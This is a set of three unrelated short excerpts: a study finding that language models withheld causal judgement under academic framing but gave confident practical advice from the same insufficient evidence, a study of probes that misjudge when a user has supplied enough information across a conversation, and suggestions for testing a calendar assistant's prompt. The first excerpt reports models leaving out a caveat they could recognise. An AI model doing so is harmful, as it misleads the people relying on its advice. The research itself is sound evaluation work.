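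The models withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of their responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice based on the same evidence. Of the 200 responses to practical prompts for concrete recommendations or a rationale, only one was cautious.

Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 71% to 100% of the responses became appropriately cautious. The models could evidently recognise the problem but had not mentioned it when giving advice. Because the evidence was insufficient in every scenario, the experiment does not show whether the reminder would also make the models too cautious when the evidence was good.

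Probes trained on single questions did poorly in conversations. Kamiński and colleagues tested them on 423 conversations they had written, in which the user revealed one detail of a task at a time. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models, the probes' AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55. The probes also typically indicated that the user had provided enough information one or two turns before they had.

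All six examples in the calendar prompt are short, single requests, so they may not prepare the assistant for "Plan a two-hour workshop with Priya on Friday", where checking her calendar is only one step. The developer could test this request alongside one for a workshop that the user will run alone, then repeat both tests with the details spread over several messages. When the workshop includes Priya, the assistant should say that it cannot confirm when she is free, even if it writes the rest of the plan.
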